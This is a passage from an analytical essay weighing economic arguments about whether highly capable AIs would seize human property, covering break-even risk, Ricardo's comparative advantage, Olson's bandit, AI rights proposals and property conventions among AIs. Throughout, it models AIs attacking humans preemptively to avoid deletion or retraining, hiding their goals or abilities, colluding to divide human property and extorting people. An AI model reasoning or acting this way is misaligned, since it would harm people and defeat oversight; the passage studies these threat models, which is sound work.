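Owning little makes people a less tempting target, but it also leaves them with less to fight with. If both sides' weapons were equally good, humans with 1 percent of the resources would win 1 percent of the time, and the AI would exactly break even by attacking. If the AI's weapons were a hundred times better, its risk of losing would be about a hundredth of what it would take to protect people. Owning little is therefore reassuring only if people can create more danger than their wealth suggests.

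Humans might be able to retaliate against an AI that seized their property if they controlled something it depends on, such as its power supply. Goldstein points out that other weapons could be useless or hard to use. Germs and poison gas may not harm software, and bombing a data centre inside a city would kill people living nearby.

War damage protects people in the third column because it falls mostly on the AI's own holdings. If fighting destroyed only half of what humans had, an AI facing people with a 1 percent share would gain half as much by winning, so it would accept a risk of up to half a percent instead of 1 percent. People can make seizure less attractive by burning their own property, but this leaves the AI worse off than before only if the seizure also uses up something the AI already has.

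Assuming that the AI would lose everything if it failed also makes humans look safer. An AI with hidden backup copies might lose only a tenth of its holdings, and it would then accept about a 9 percent risk of failure to gain a 1 percent share. But a smaller risk would deter an AI that was easily satisfied, like those Shulman proposed.

An AI that is one of many has less to lose by stealing than a single dominant AI does. In the earlier example, one of ten equal AIs could go from 9 percent of everything to 19 by robbing humans, so it would break even at a 53 percent chance of losing all it had. A single dominant AI would break even at 10 percent. Human owners would be safer with ten AIs than with one only if the other nine made the attempt much riskier, either by defending the humans or by trying to take the property themselves.

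The rule also compares seizing now with never seizing, but an AI can wait. Suppose an attempt today would fail 30 percent of the time, and an attempt in five years would fail 0.1 percent of the time. If humans own half of everything, the AI could profitably attack today. But by waiting, it would avoid a serious risk of losing everything and give up only five years' use of the humans' half. So a risk that would deter an AI from attacking today may only delay the seizure.

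If the AI waits, people whose holdings don't grow will also own a shrinking share of total wealth, until seizing that share may no longer be worth even a small risk. This doesn't protect shareholders whose holdings grow with the AI economy. The AI would have a reason to act sooner if it expected people to retrain it or build a rival in the meantime.

### An army the AI cannot control

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans suggested a cost of seizure that might not shrink as an AI improves. He begins with a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything from every weaker one at no cost. In this economy, an AI that wants paperclips and is stronger than all humans takes all the resources it can use.

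He then supposes that the AI starts with no power and has to spend resources to get it. If each increase in power brings in more resources than the AI spent on it, the AI keeps adding power until it can take everything.

Gans reaches a different result by assuming that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. A paperclip AI that switched on such a subordinate would create something stronger than itself, with different aims and a use for every available resource. The subordinate would take everyone's metal, including its maker's, and the paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it leaves the subordinate off. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would then get resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence couldn't make people worse off.

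He doubts that a superintelligence could simply tell the subordinate to collect resources, hand them over and stop, because the subordinate could never be sure that its maker had enough or wouldn't need it again, and so would keep gathering power. But he accepts that his result fails if an AI can increase its own power while keeping its original goal. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, assumes that a superintelligence would be strong enough to control its subordinates.

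Gans's argument depends almost entirely on his two assumptions. An AI might run a million copies of itself, all with the goal of making paperclips, and have some of them learn to fight. It might not need to build an army if people had already put AIs in charge of their armies. Developers face the control problem that Gans describes but keep switching on more capable AIs, and an AI in a race with rivals might do the same.

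A weaker version of his argument is more convincing. Suppose an AI has a 0.1 percent chance of losing to the humans and a 2 percent chance that the forces it builds will turn on it. Its total risk of failure is about 2.1 percent. By the break-even rule, a risk that size would protect people who hold 1 percent of everything, but not people who hold half. The protection would last only until the AI learned to build subordinates it could trust.

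## Would trade pay an AI better than theft?

An AI loses less by fighting humans as its lead over them grows, so in the long run the threat of a fight is poor protection for what humans own. Trade might protect it better. An AI that robs people also loses what it could have earned by trading with them (*T* in the earlier inequality), and some economists and lawyers think this loss could stay large however capable the AI becomes. Their argument goes back to David Ricardo, who showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

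In his essay about the Sun, Yudkowsky imagines two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. He then argues against the conclusion people draw from this example.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both. But in the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2¼ buns, while Sylvania could make only 1½. Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, so it has a comparative advantage in hot dogs. If Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 buns, both countries get what they want with less work.

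The gain from trade doesn't depend on how far ahead Freedonia is. If it became a thousand times faster at making both hot dogs and buns, it would still give up 2¼ buns for each hot dog it made, so it would still gain by buying some from Sylvania. That is why some people expect even a superintelligence to trade with humans.

### Working for less than it costs to live

Yudkowsky objects that the calculation assumes both sides will go on existing. It compares trade with no trade and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land.

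Suppose every hour of work in the table uses an hour's output from a power station, and each country has its own. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. Taking Sylvania's power station would give it the 50 hours Sylvania had been using, so Freedonia would gain more from theft unless the seizure used up more than 49 hours. Theft becomes more attractive relative to trade as Freedonia's lead grows. Once Freedonia is a thousand times faster, buying the same 15 hot dogs saves it 3.6 seconds, but the power station still gives it 50 hours.

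Yudkowsky compares buying sunlight from a superintelligence to getting $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if Arnault would enjoy the cookie enough to pay $77, he won't while a shop sells it for less. Similarly, people would have to offer the AI something that it valued more than the sunlight they wanted and that it couldn't make more efficiently itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people were more efficient than the AI at turning sunlight into things it values.

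He points out that horses went to glue factories after cars arrived, and nothing in Ricardo's argument rules that out. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), counts 3.25 million working horses in England in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Clark remarks that all the English horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but it would not have paid for their feed. If a tractor ploughs a field for $5 and a horse eats $8 worth of oats doing the same work, the farmer will use the tractor even though the horse can still plough.

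At the peak, feed for horses and mules also took up roughly a quarter of American cropland. A farmer who bought a tractor could use the land that had grown feed to grow food for sale.

But horses never owned anything. A horse that securely owned a hayfield could have lived on the hay without pulling a plough, as a landlord lives on rent. The horse figures are therefore good evidence that a worker's labour can be worth less than the cost of keeping the worker alive, but not evidence about whether farmers would have respected a horse's property rights, because no farmer ever had to make that choice.

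### An AI that needs zinc

The economist Henry Thompson argues that an AI could have reason not to steal from humans even if it were overwhelmingly strong. He imagines an AI that is indifferent to humans and needs zinc, which they own, to make paperclips. He first assumes that humans can still punish the AI, then removes their advantages one at a time.

In Thompson's baseline, the AI gains most by stealing the zinc and getting away with it, less by buying it, and least by stealing it and being punished. Humans might fine the AI, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access, but they will do so only if punishing the theft costs them less than letting it go. If they would lose $10 million of zinc and could punish the AI for $3 million, their threat is credible and the AI buys. If they would lose only $2 million, they would let the theft go, so the AI steals. He compares this to the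 crime that societies put up with because preventing all of it would be too expensive. An AI could exploit this by stealing $2 million at a time, unless humans were willing to lose money punishing small thefts to discourage more of them.

Thompson then supposes that humans can't punish the AI at all, but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area and never return. A patient AI therefore skims, taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people stay. It never pays for zinc, because skimming is cheaper and no one can stop it.

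Competition among AIs protects people only if a rival AI would take less from them. Thompson assumes that it would, perhaps because it needs less zinc. Competition also protects only what people can take with them when they leave. An engineer can take her skills and perhaps some of her equipment, but a farmer can't move a field, so competition would do more for workers than for landowners.

### Taxing instead of stealing

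If a single AI has no serious rivals, people have nowhere else to go. Thompson thinks this could make the AI more careful with them, because it can expect to collect everything they will ever produce. He takes the idea from Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles and rules a territory has a reason to leave his subjects enough to keep working. Olson called this an encompassing interest.

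In Thompson's notation, *S* is what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, *s* is what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* is what it would get each year by taxing people instead. (This *T* is not the one in the earlier inequality.) With *δ* as the AI's discount factor (near 1 if it is patient), taxing forever is worth

*T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *δ*),

and stealing is worth

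*S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* and rearranging, the AI prefers to tax if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI would get this year by stealing. The left-hand side is the drop in its takings from the first year to later years, discounted by one year.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 20 and *s* is 5, the AI taxes only if *δ* is at least 80/95, or about 0.84. Thompson expects a superintelligence to easily meet this kind of condition. Unlike a human, an AI with backup copies has no natural lifespan, so almost all of its existence lies in the future.

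However, even an AI that expects to live forever may gain more by stealing. By taxing, it gives up 80 now to get 15 more in every later year, a return of just under 19 percent a year. If it can earn more than that by investing the 80 in its own factories, it should steal. An AI whose industry doubled every year would earn 100 percent, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.5. It would then choose tax over theft only if it could collect at least 52.5 a year, assuming the tax didn't grow.

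Rivals can also make theft the better choice for an AI. Suppose an AI has a discount factor of 0.99 but thinks there is a one in five chance each year that another AI will take over its territory. Its effective discount factor is about 0.79, low enough that it steals. If ten AIs shared the tax on the same people, each would collect only 2 a year, while the first to steal could take all 100. A single dominant AI is more likely than one in a crowded or unstable society of AIs to behave like Olson's settled bandit.

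### When the AI can use the land itself

Thompson assumes that *T* is greater than *s*, meaning the AI collects more each year by taxing people than it would after taking everything they own. His reason is that people who have lost everything have little incentive to produce more and may lack the tools to do so. This assumption makes sense if the AI depends on them to produce the zinc.

But an AI that took a zinc mine could run it with its own machines. If the machines brought in 30 a year while the human owners could pay only 20 in tax, *s* would be greater than *T*. The table compares this case with Thompson's assumption, using the same values of *S* and *T* as before.

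| Discount factor | Taxing forever | Stealing, if later takings are 5 a year | Stealing, if the AI's machines earn 30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 105 | 130 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 145 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 595 | 3,070 |

In the last column, the AI always prefers to steal, because the threshold for *δ* would be 80/70 and a discount factor can't be above 1. The AI's patience helps the owner only if *T* is greater than *s*. Otherwise, a more patient AI places more value on the years when it will have the mine.

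Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. The zinc mine is a counterexample. If no one can punish the AI and it can make more from the mine than it could collect in tax, it will take the mine however patient it is. Being able to leave doesn't protect the owners' property, because they can't take the mine with them.

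He defends his assumption only in a footnote, which appeals to comparative advantage. The AI might be better than humans at producing zinc, he writes, but its computing power could be more useful for designing nanomachines or solving problems in interstellar engineering. It would then leave the zinc to humans. This is Ricardo's argument again, and it has the same gap. The AI might do better by taking the mine and building simple machines to dig the zinc.

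Thompson's argument also gives an AI a reason to preserve people's productivity, but not their property. He acknowledges that it would apply equally well if the AI enslaved people, since a patient slave-owner would feed them and provide healthcare and education if this made them produce more. Even if they were well cared for, enslaved people would own nothing. People who live off income from property could be in even more danger, because a field produces as much wheat without its idle owner.

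Even a taxed owner might keep little beyond legal title. Thompson suggests that an AI could commit to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would feel safe investing more. No court could enforce this commitment, but the AI would lose future tax if people stopped trusting it. As elsewhere in the model, that loss would matter to the AI only as long as it needed what people produced.

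### Payment in advance

Thompson's last case is an AI that expects only one chance to take anything, perhaps because several AIs have weak claims on the same people. It has no future tax revenue to protect, so if people build up a large stock of zinc, the AI takes it.

His solution comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. People produce only enough to live on, so there is little to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay first and wait for them to produce the zinc. It will pay if the discounted value of the later delivery is greater than what it could get by ignoring them. For example, if the zinc is worth 10 to the AI on delivery and its next best use of the effort is worth 8, it pays in advance as long as it values next period's gains at 80 percent or more of today's. People keep their promise because the AI would otherwise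 come back and take what little they have.

This is a clever way to protect future work, but most property already exists. The owner of a house, a factory or a mine can't deter theft by threatening not to build it. The zinc is already in the ground too, so refusing to mine it would only delay the theft. Thompson assumes that the AI would rather ignore poor people than rob them, but this is plausible only if the land they live on has nothing the AI wants.

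### A prisoner's dilemma with AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), published in the *Virginia Law Review*, makes a more cautious case for trade. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher who applied the bargaining account of war to AI. They consider AIs of moderate power, which might win a fight with humans but would risk a lot by starting one. They think current law pushes both sides towards that fight.

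A company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at any time. If the AI's goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the police would help if the AI resisted. The AI therefore has a reason to disarm humans first. Salib and Goldstein represent the choice with the payoffs below, where the AI's payoff comes first in each cell. An attack by humans can mean just switching the AI off.

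| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

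Threatening the AI with harsher punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to delete it. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only with the right payoffs. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, humans could go on exploiting the AI's labour and let it keep 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war. Humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no division would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and humans would want more than 3,000. The AI would also have to trust humans to keep honouring a right that cost them money.

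Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They have ordinary business in mind, such as an AI inventing a vaccine in return for computer time. They don't expect the two sides to sign a contract promising not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to hear the case.

Such deals create a prisoner's dilemma, because a buyer who has received the goods would rather not pay. A court that makes the buyer pay removes the temptation. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3 from an honest trade and only 2 if someone cheats and ends up in court. The two sides can trade repeatedly but fight only once. After 1,667 honest trades, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

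### How much trade is enough?

That total counts a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. If future gains are discounted, it can be that no number of rounds is enough, although Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more rounds of trade. With a discount factor of *δ* per round, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − *δ*), which is greater than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If *δ* is 0.99, trading forever is worth 300.

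A discount factor of 0.9994 is very demanding if the AI trades once a year but easy to meet if it trades every day, since it can then value next year's gains at about 80 percent of today's. The choice depends on how much the AI earns from trade in a year compared with what it could seize. For example, an AI that discounts the future by 5 percent a year needs to earn at least 250 a year from trade to leave a prize of 5,000 alone.

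For property, this means people are safest if they contribute a lot and own little. A village of skilled workers with small houses might easily meet the 5 percent test, but Trammell and Patel's heirs, who own galaxies and do no work, would fail it.

Even if trade is worth more than war, each side has to believe that the other will choose it. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either goes hungry if the other leaves to chase a hare. An AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking too. Under their payoffs, an AI that would earn 5,001 from trade should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below about 0.1 percent. That threshold rises to 50 percent if it would earn 6,000, and to 83 percent if it would earn 10,000. Salib and Goldstein are right that large gains from trade make peace much easier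 to reach, but gains only slightly larger than what the AI could get by attacking barely help.

They suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans mean to cooperate. They would also attach duties, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight. An AI with money and contracts would have something to lose by breaking these rules.

The cited evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But everyone involved was human, and neither side could replace the other's workers with cheaper machines.

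In a 2025 interview with Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib gave a more lopsided example. He said the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without much military difficulty, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. This shows that a much stronger party may prefer trade. But Americans can't grow that coffee more cheaply by replacing the Guatemalans, whereas an AI might be able to produce goods more cheaply by replacing the humans who make them.

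Salib also accepted that peace could break down early if both sides knew when trade would stop being worthwhile. Suppose everyone expects the AI to need nothing from humans after ten years. Humans would then expect an attack in year ten, which gives them a reason to strike in year nine. The AI can work this out too, so it has a reason to strike in year eight, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about the date weakens this reasoning, so people might be safer if nobody knew when their labour would become worthless.

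### Would human work stay worth buying?

Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal fails once humans have nothing to sell. Owners could sell their land and minerals to AIs, and a sale might be better for both sides than a war. But owners can sell each thing only once. An owner who sells for future payments then holds only the AI's promise, which the AI may have no further reason to keep.

People can keep trading their labour for longer because they can sell it again every day. Humans may remain better than AIs at some delicate physical work for a while. Once they no longer are, Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. They imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than humans at everything, including maintaining its own computers. If it hires people to do the maintenance, it can use more of its computing power to look for primes. The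 better it gets at finding primes, the more of them it gives up by doing anything else, so the more it would be willing to pay people for maintenance.

This avoids the problem with Freedonia, where productivity rose equally in every task. It works only if people save the AI a scarce resource without using much of it. Salib and Goldstein say that if the AI is short of chips, it has reason to hire people, since their work doesn't use any. If it is short of energy, it has reason to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

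That second possibility is hard to dismiss. By the figures given earlier, growing one person's food takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the light into electricity would produce at least 2,000 watts on the same land. If a machine could do the person's job on less than 2,000 watts, the AI would get more out of the land by replacing the crops with panels.

Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors, so that energy was no longer its main constraint. It could presumably also build more chip factories. A shortage of chips is a good reason to hire people while factories are hard to build, but it is less likely to last than a shortage of land, raw materials or room to get rid of waste heat, all of which people use.

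Filan also raised the problems that a human wage can be positive but too low to live on, and that an AI might find it harder to explain a job than to do it. Even sweeping around the computers could be complicated to explain if some parts could be touched only with a particular kind of broom. Salib agreed in the interview that either problem could occur, and that wages could fall almost to zero if far more people wanted work than AIs needed.

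Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could keep some jobs for humans by forbidding AIs to get better at certain tasks that people still do best, though they acknowledge that this would make trade less productive. The ban might also be hard to enforce against an AI that was hiding its ability to do the work well. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if AIs are so powerful that they would lose nothing by fighting and gain nothing from trade, so they expect rights to make no difference in that case.

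### Giving AIs their freedom

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, draws on an earlier version of Salib and Goldstein's argument. He expects the first AIs with independent goals to be too weak to take over the world. Their makers could delete them at any time, so they would have good reason to hide what they wanted or try to escape. Barnett would let such AIs own themselves, hold property and make contracts if they asked to. An AI that wanted paperclips could then earn money and buy them openly, while theft would risk getting it shut down.

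He thinks humans would lose little from this if AIs turned out to share their goals, because those AIs could give their earnings back. He would use it alongside other safety measures, and would not grant every right an AI asked for.

One commenter compared the proposal to giving burglars money so that they needn't sneak around at night. Whatever the law allows, an AI that could get more by breaking it has a reason to look for ways to do so. For example, an AI that wants to make paperclips can make more if it owns property, but it might make even more if it could also release a pandemic without getting caught.

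Barnett replied that cheating usually fails because societies change their rules when it starts to work. He expects AIs to learn to cooperate for the same practical reasons that people adopted contracts and property. The commenter thought this underestimated how much people care about fitting in. In a society where about 99 percent of people want to follow the norms, they will punish the other 1 percent even when doing so hurts them. If almost no AI cared about the norms, the AI police and judges wouldn't either. Barnett may be right that AIs would obey well-enforced rules, but he gives little reason to expect AIs to enforce them for humans.

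The commenter's more serious objection was that all the AIs could gain by taking human property together, and would not have to fear one another if they had agreed how to divide it. They might avoid a war by offering humans a deal, but if humans had little to sell and little chance of winning, the deal would amount to extortion. Another AI could make a new demand five minutes later. As the humans' position got worse, the best offer they received could eventually be a painless death.

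Barnett thinks AIs would have less reason to harm humans as humans lost influence. Hardly anyone today has a reason to attack hunter-gatherers, he argues, because they don't stand in anyone's way. The argument is a good reason to expect AIs to stop seeing humans as rivals, but it is less reassuring about property, since a logging company can want a forest without feeling threatened by the people who live there. Barnett adds that people, unlike wild animals, can negotiate and keep agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to stay useful.

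He also doubts that extortion would leave people worse off than if no one had built AIs. If AIs made the economy a hundred times larger and left humans with a tenth of it, people would be ten times richer than before. Barnett would be satisfied if humans had a comfortable retirement. But retired people don't sell their labour, so an AI would lose no useful work by cutting off their income. It would need another reason to respect their property, such as fear for its own holdings, which Assadi's argument relies on.

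## Would AIs that take human property put their own at risk?

People with nothing left to sell are in a similar position to pensioners, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks they could be about as safe. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Nobody would look for a country full of short, stupid and sickly people, and few would study surveys of each country's values. A worker would want a country that valued her skills, while a retiree would care more about low prices, friends nearby and a government that limited theft.

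Hanson was responding to students who wanted future robots to be weak and easy to kill, and to AI experts who mainly wanted robots to have the right values. He thought both groups should care more about law. While robots are only somewhat more capable than people, he argued, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are vastly more capable, people are like retirees choosing a country to live in. Hanson expected a long and prosperous retirement if the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

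The argument depends almost entirely on that condition. Robots would lose a lot by fighting one another, so they would have good reason to want some kind of law, but that law could protect only robots. One reader of the post also objected that this kind of fair dealing depends on competition among robots and would end if a single power took control.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights*, published at the end of 2025, tries to explain why AIs would extend their law to humans. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. In February 2026 he defended the essay on the podcast AXRP against its host, Daniel Filan. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't assume that AIs will want to buy human work.

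Assadi treats secure property as a focal point, a rule that parties settle on because each expects the others to follow it. The economist Thomas Schelling's classic example is two people who have to meet in New York but can't contact each other. Many people would go to Grand Central Station at noon because they would expect the other person to think of it too.

1. Property solves problems that AIs would have too. A woman who owns a house doesn't have to go from door to door every night looking for an empty one, and a man who keeps his restaurant's profits has a reason to clean the floors.
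2. It does this only while owners expect others to leave their things alone.
3. If AIs took everything humans own, each AI would wonder whether it was next. AIs would work and invest less, so there would also be less for the others to buy.
4. An AI can't count on being useful forever. Newer AIs will eventually replace it, and it will then be an idle owner living on its savings.
5. AIs therefore have a selfish reason to protect idle owners, including humans.

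Assadi's example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would win any war that followed. Their some 340 million people would get about $3,000 each. Assadi thinks the other states don't do this partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterwards.

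A rough calculation supports him. American households have about $180 trillion, or more than $500,000 per person. By the break-even rule used earlier for the risk of losing a fight, taking a share *f* of everything is a mistake if it adds more than *f* to the taker's chance of losing all it has. Alaska is about 1/180 of the total, so an added risk of 0.6 percent would make seizing it a mistake. In an AI economy, a slight fear among AIs of being next could likewise protect humans if they owned little, but not if they owned half of everything.

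Filan replied that he was in much the same position as an Alaskan, which is why a seizure there would worry him. AIs that do all the useful work might not see themselves as being in the same position as idle humans. Assadi cites the total collapse of output under Soviet Russia's War Communism as evidence, but this doesn't settle the question, because the state took property from people who were doing the work.

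Assadi argues that strong property rights come from the needs of large economies, which AIs would have too, and not from human feelings. He notes that among hunter-gatherers, a skilled hunter usually has to share his kill. If he refuses, the others ridicule him, then shun him, and may murder him. Assadi's argument is a good reason to think AIs would want some rule about who gets what. But the hunter-gatherers had a rule too, and it required the hunter to give up food because sharing suited the group when luck in hunting varied. AIs could also settle on a rule that takes property from some owners.

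### When bystanders defend an owner

A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* brought up work by the biologist John Maynard Smith, who showed how respect for ownership can arise without courts or police. Suppose two equally strong animals meet at a territory worth 10 to either of them. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury equivalent to losing 20. Now suppose every animal fights for territory it already holds and gives way elsewhere. An intruder that broke this convention would have an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 20, for an average loss of 5, so it does better to give way. The commenter compared this to a cafeteria, where whoever sits down first keeps the seat.

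The result changes when the parties are unequal, because with these numbers an intruder gains by fighting whenever its chance of winning is above two-thirds. An AI with a 99 percent chance of beating a human owner would gain 9.7 on average. The convention can protect an owner this weak only if someone else intervenes, so Assadi's argument depends on what bystanders do.

*Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) studies an extreme case in which any coalition can rob a weaker one at no cost and with certainty, and finds that a stable balance of power can exist even then. For example, suppose that power depends on wealth, and that one AI holds half of all wealth while two others hold a quarter each. If the largest AI robs one of the others, it will have more than half and can then rob the third. The third AI can foresee this, so it sides with the victim. Together they have as much power as the robber,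 so the robbery fails.

*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) describes a similar result by the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin about military juntas. Suppose four members have powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3, and the stronger side always wins. Any of the others could remove the weakest member, but then the member with 20 could also remove the remaining two, who have only 18 between them. The members with 11 and 7 therefore protect the weakest member for their own sake.

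Humans could be as safe as the junta's weakest member if they held the balance of power. But suppose three AIs have powers of 20, 11 and 10, and humans have 0.5. Without the humans, the two smaller AIs can still hold off the largest, because their combined power is 21. The AIs can divide up human property without upsetting the balance among themselves, so none of them has to fear losing its own property next.

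Balances of this kind may also be rarer than the examples suggest. In Polborn and Polborn's model, luck affects who wins a fight, and a member can start one without first finding an ally. Most three-way balances then break down, and once fighting starts, power almost always ends up with one survivor. A balance lasts only if the three differ substantially in power and the outcome of a fight is neither too random nor too predictable.

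Members of these juntas can't make binding promises. This protects the weak, because anyone considering joining a robbery expects the other robbers to turn on them afterwards. If AIs could promise to split the loot and leave one another alone, and could prove they meant it, the weak would lose much of that protection.

### Three grades of AI

On AXRP, Assadi imagined a future with idle humans at the bottom and three grades of AI above them, all doing useful work. The A AIs are the weakest and the C AIs are the best. He thought that if the B and C AIs proposed to rob the humans, the A AIs would see that they could be robbed next.

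Filan replied that AIs could distinguish between owners who do something useful and owners who don't, and that the A AIs would be safe because they are useful. Assadi answered that the A AIs would one day be obsolete too, with savings but no work, and would then regret having helped to establish that others may rob owners who do nothing useful.

How much they would regret it depends on the numbers. Suppose an A AI can join the seizure and get a cut worth *g*. It expects to become obsolete in *t* years with savings of *W*. By joining, it raises the chance that newer AIs will then take those savings by *q*. With a discount factor of *δ* per year, it does better to defend human titles if

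*q* × *δᵗ* × *W* > *g*.

The table uses a discount factor of 0.95.

| Situation | *q* | *t* | *W* | *g* | Expected loss from joining | What the A AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will soon be obsolete | 50% | 10 | 20 | 1 | 6.0 | Defends humans |
| It will be useful for a century | 50% | 100 | 20 | 1 | 0.06 | Joins |
| It will have saved little | 50% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Joins |
| Humans own a great deal | 50% | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6.0 | Joins |
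| Only humans are fair game | 1% | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.12 | Joins |

Assadi has the first row in mind. An AI that can keep upgrading itself never has to retire, so it is in an even better position than the AI in the second row. Assadi answers that people might then be able to upgrade themselves too, perhaps as digital copies of human brains. Filan thought this would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to accept upgrades, while brains did not evolve to accept them.

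Filan also wondered what would happen once someone had built the best possible AI. Assadi suggested that even a perfect engineer could become obsolete if tastes changed, since the AIs best at making one fashionable bracelet might not be the best at making the next. He said AIs might also want to retire, though he didn't want to rest the argument on that.

Workers support today's pensioners because they expect the next generation to support them, so a generation that knew it was the last would lose this reason to pay. Similarly, if the C AIs know that nothing will ever replace them, they can rob the B AIs as soon as the B AIs become useless, whatever the B AIs did earlier. The B AIs then gain nothing by sparing the A AIs, and the A AIs gain nothing by sparing humans. Each generation can still have a reason to spare the one before it if no generation knows that it is the last.

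AIs that want to protect humans may not be able to. Filan supposed that top AIs, which would never become obsolete, did 60 percent of the work and lesser AIs did the other 40 percent. Assadi thought the lesser AIs might respond to a seizure with a general strike, or at least demand higher wages. If the lesser AIs earn 40 a year between them and want 5 percent more to keep working after the seizure, the top AIs would pay an extra 2 a year. That would deter them from taking human property that brings in 1 a year, but not property that brings in 10.

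Filan pointed out that the top AIs could also seize the lesser AIs' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi replied that AIs expecting this could wreck their own data centres first, since computers are easier to ruin than land. He added that the economy might always need small, cheap models for simple repetitive work, so the top AIs would just end up building more of them. Filan thought owners of very valuable computers would make them much harder to break. They agreed this was an open question.

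### An AI that needs no one else

Assadi accepts that his argument fails for a single dominant AI, which would have no other owners to worry about. Writers who expected such an AI thought it would improve itself very quickly.

Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve their own software without more chips, at 5 to 10 percent. His estimate starts from a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. In it, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Better software lets AIs do research faster. If *r* is 2, each doubling of total research takes half as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating, but if *r* is 0.5, each takes about 40 percent longer and progress slows down.

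The evidence on *r* is noisy. Studies of soybean yields put it below 1, while estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. Assadi thinks it is about 50 percent likely that *r* has been above 1 for recent AI. His final figure is much lower because developers were adding chips and data throughout that period, whereas in an explosion the supply of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to produce their own data. They could do that for chess but not for geography.

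Assadi also expects AIs to overtake people unevenly. The AI models of late 2025 were good at programming contests but struggled to book a flight, which a person who wins such contests can almost certainly do. He therefore predicts a long period in which AIs and people need each other, and AIs acquire property under human law. He thinks the AIs will be stuck with that law by the time human work is worthless.

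His examples have dated quickly. A year later, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AIs' uneven abilities may still delay when they can do without people, but nobody has shown that the delay will be long enough for AIs to come to depend on human property law.

### Promises that only AIs can make

If AIs could trust one another completely, they would not need a convention about property to keep the peace. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest how AIs might establish that trust. Two AIs could inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, or redesign themselves to make the inspection easier. They could also jointly build a successor to represent them both. People couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

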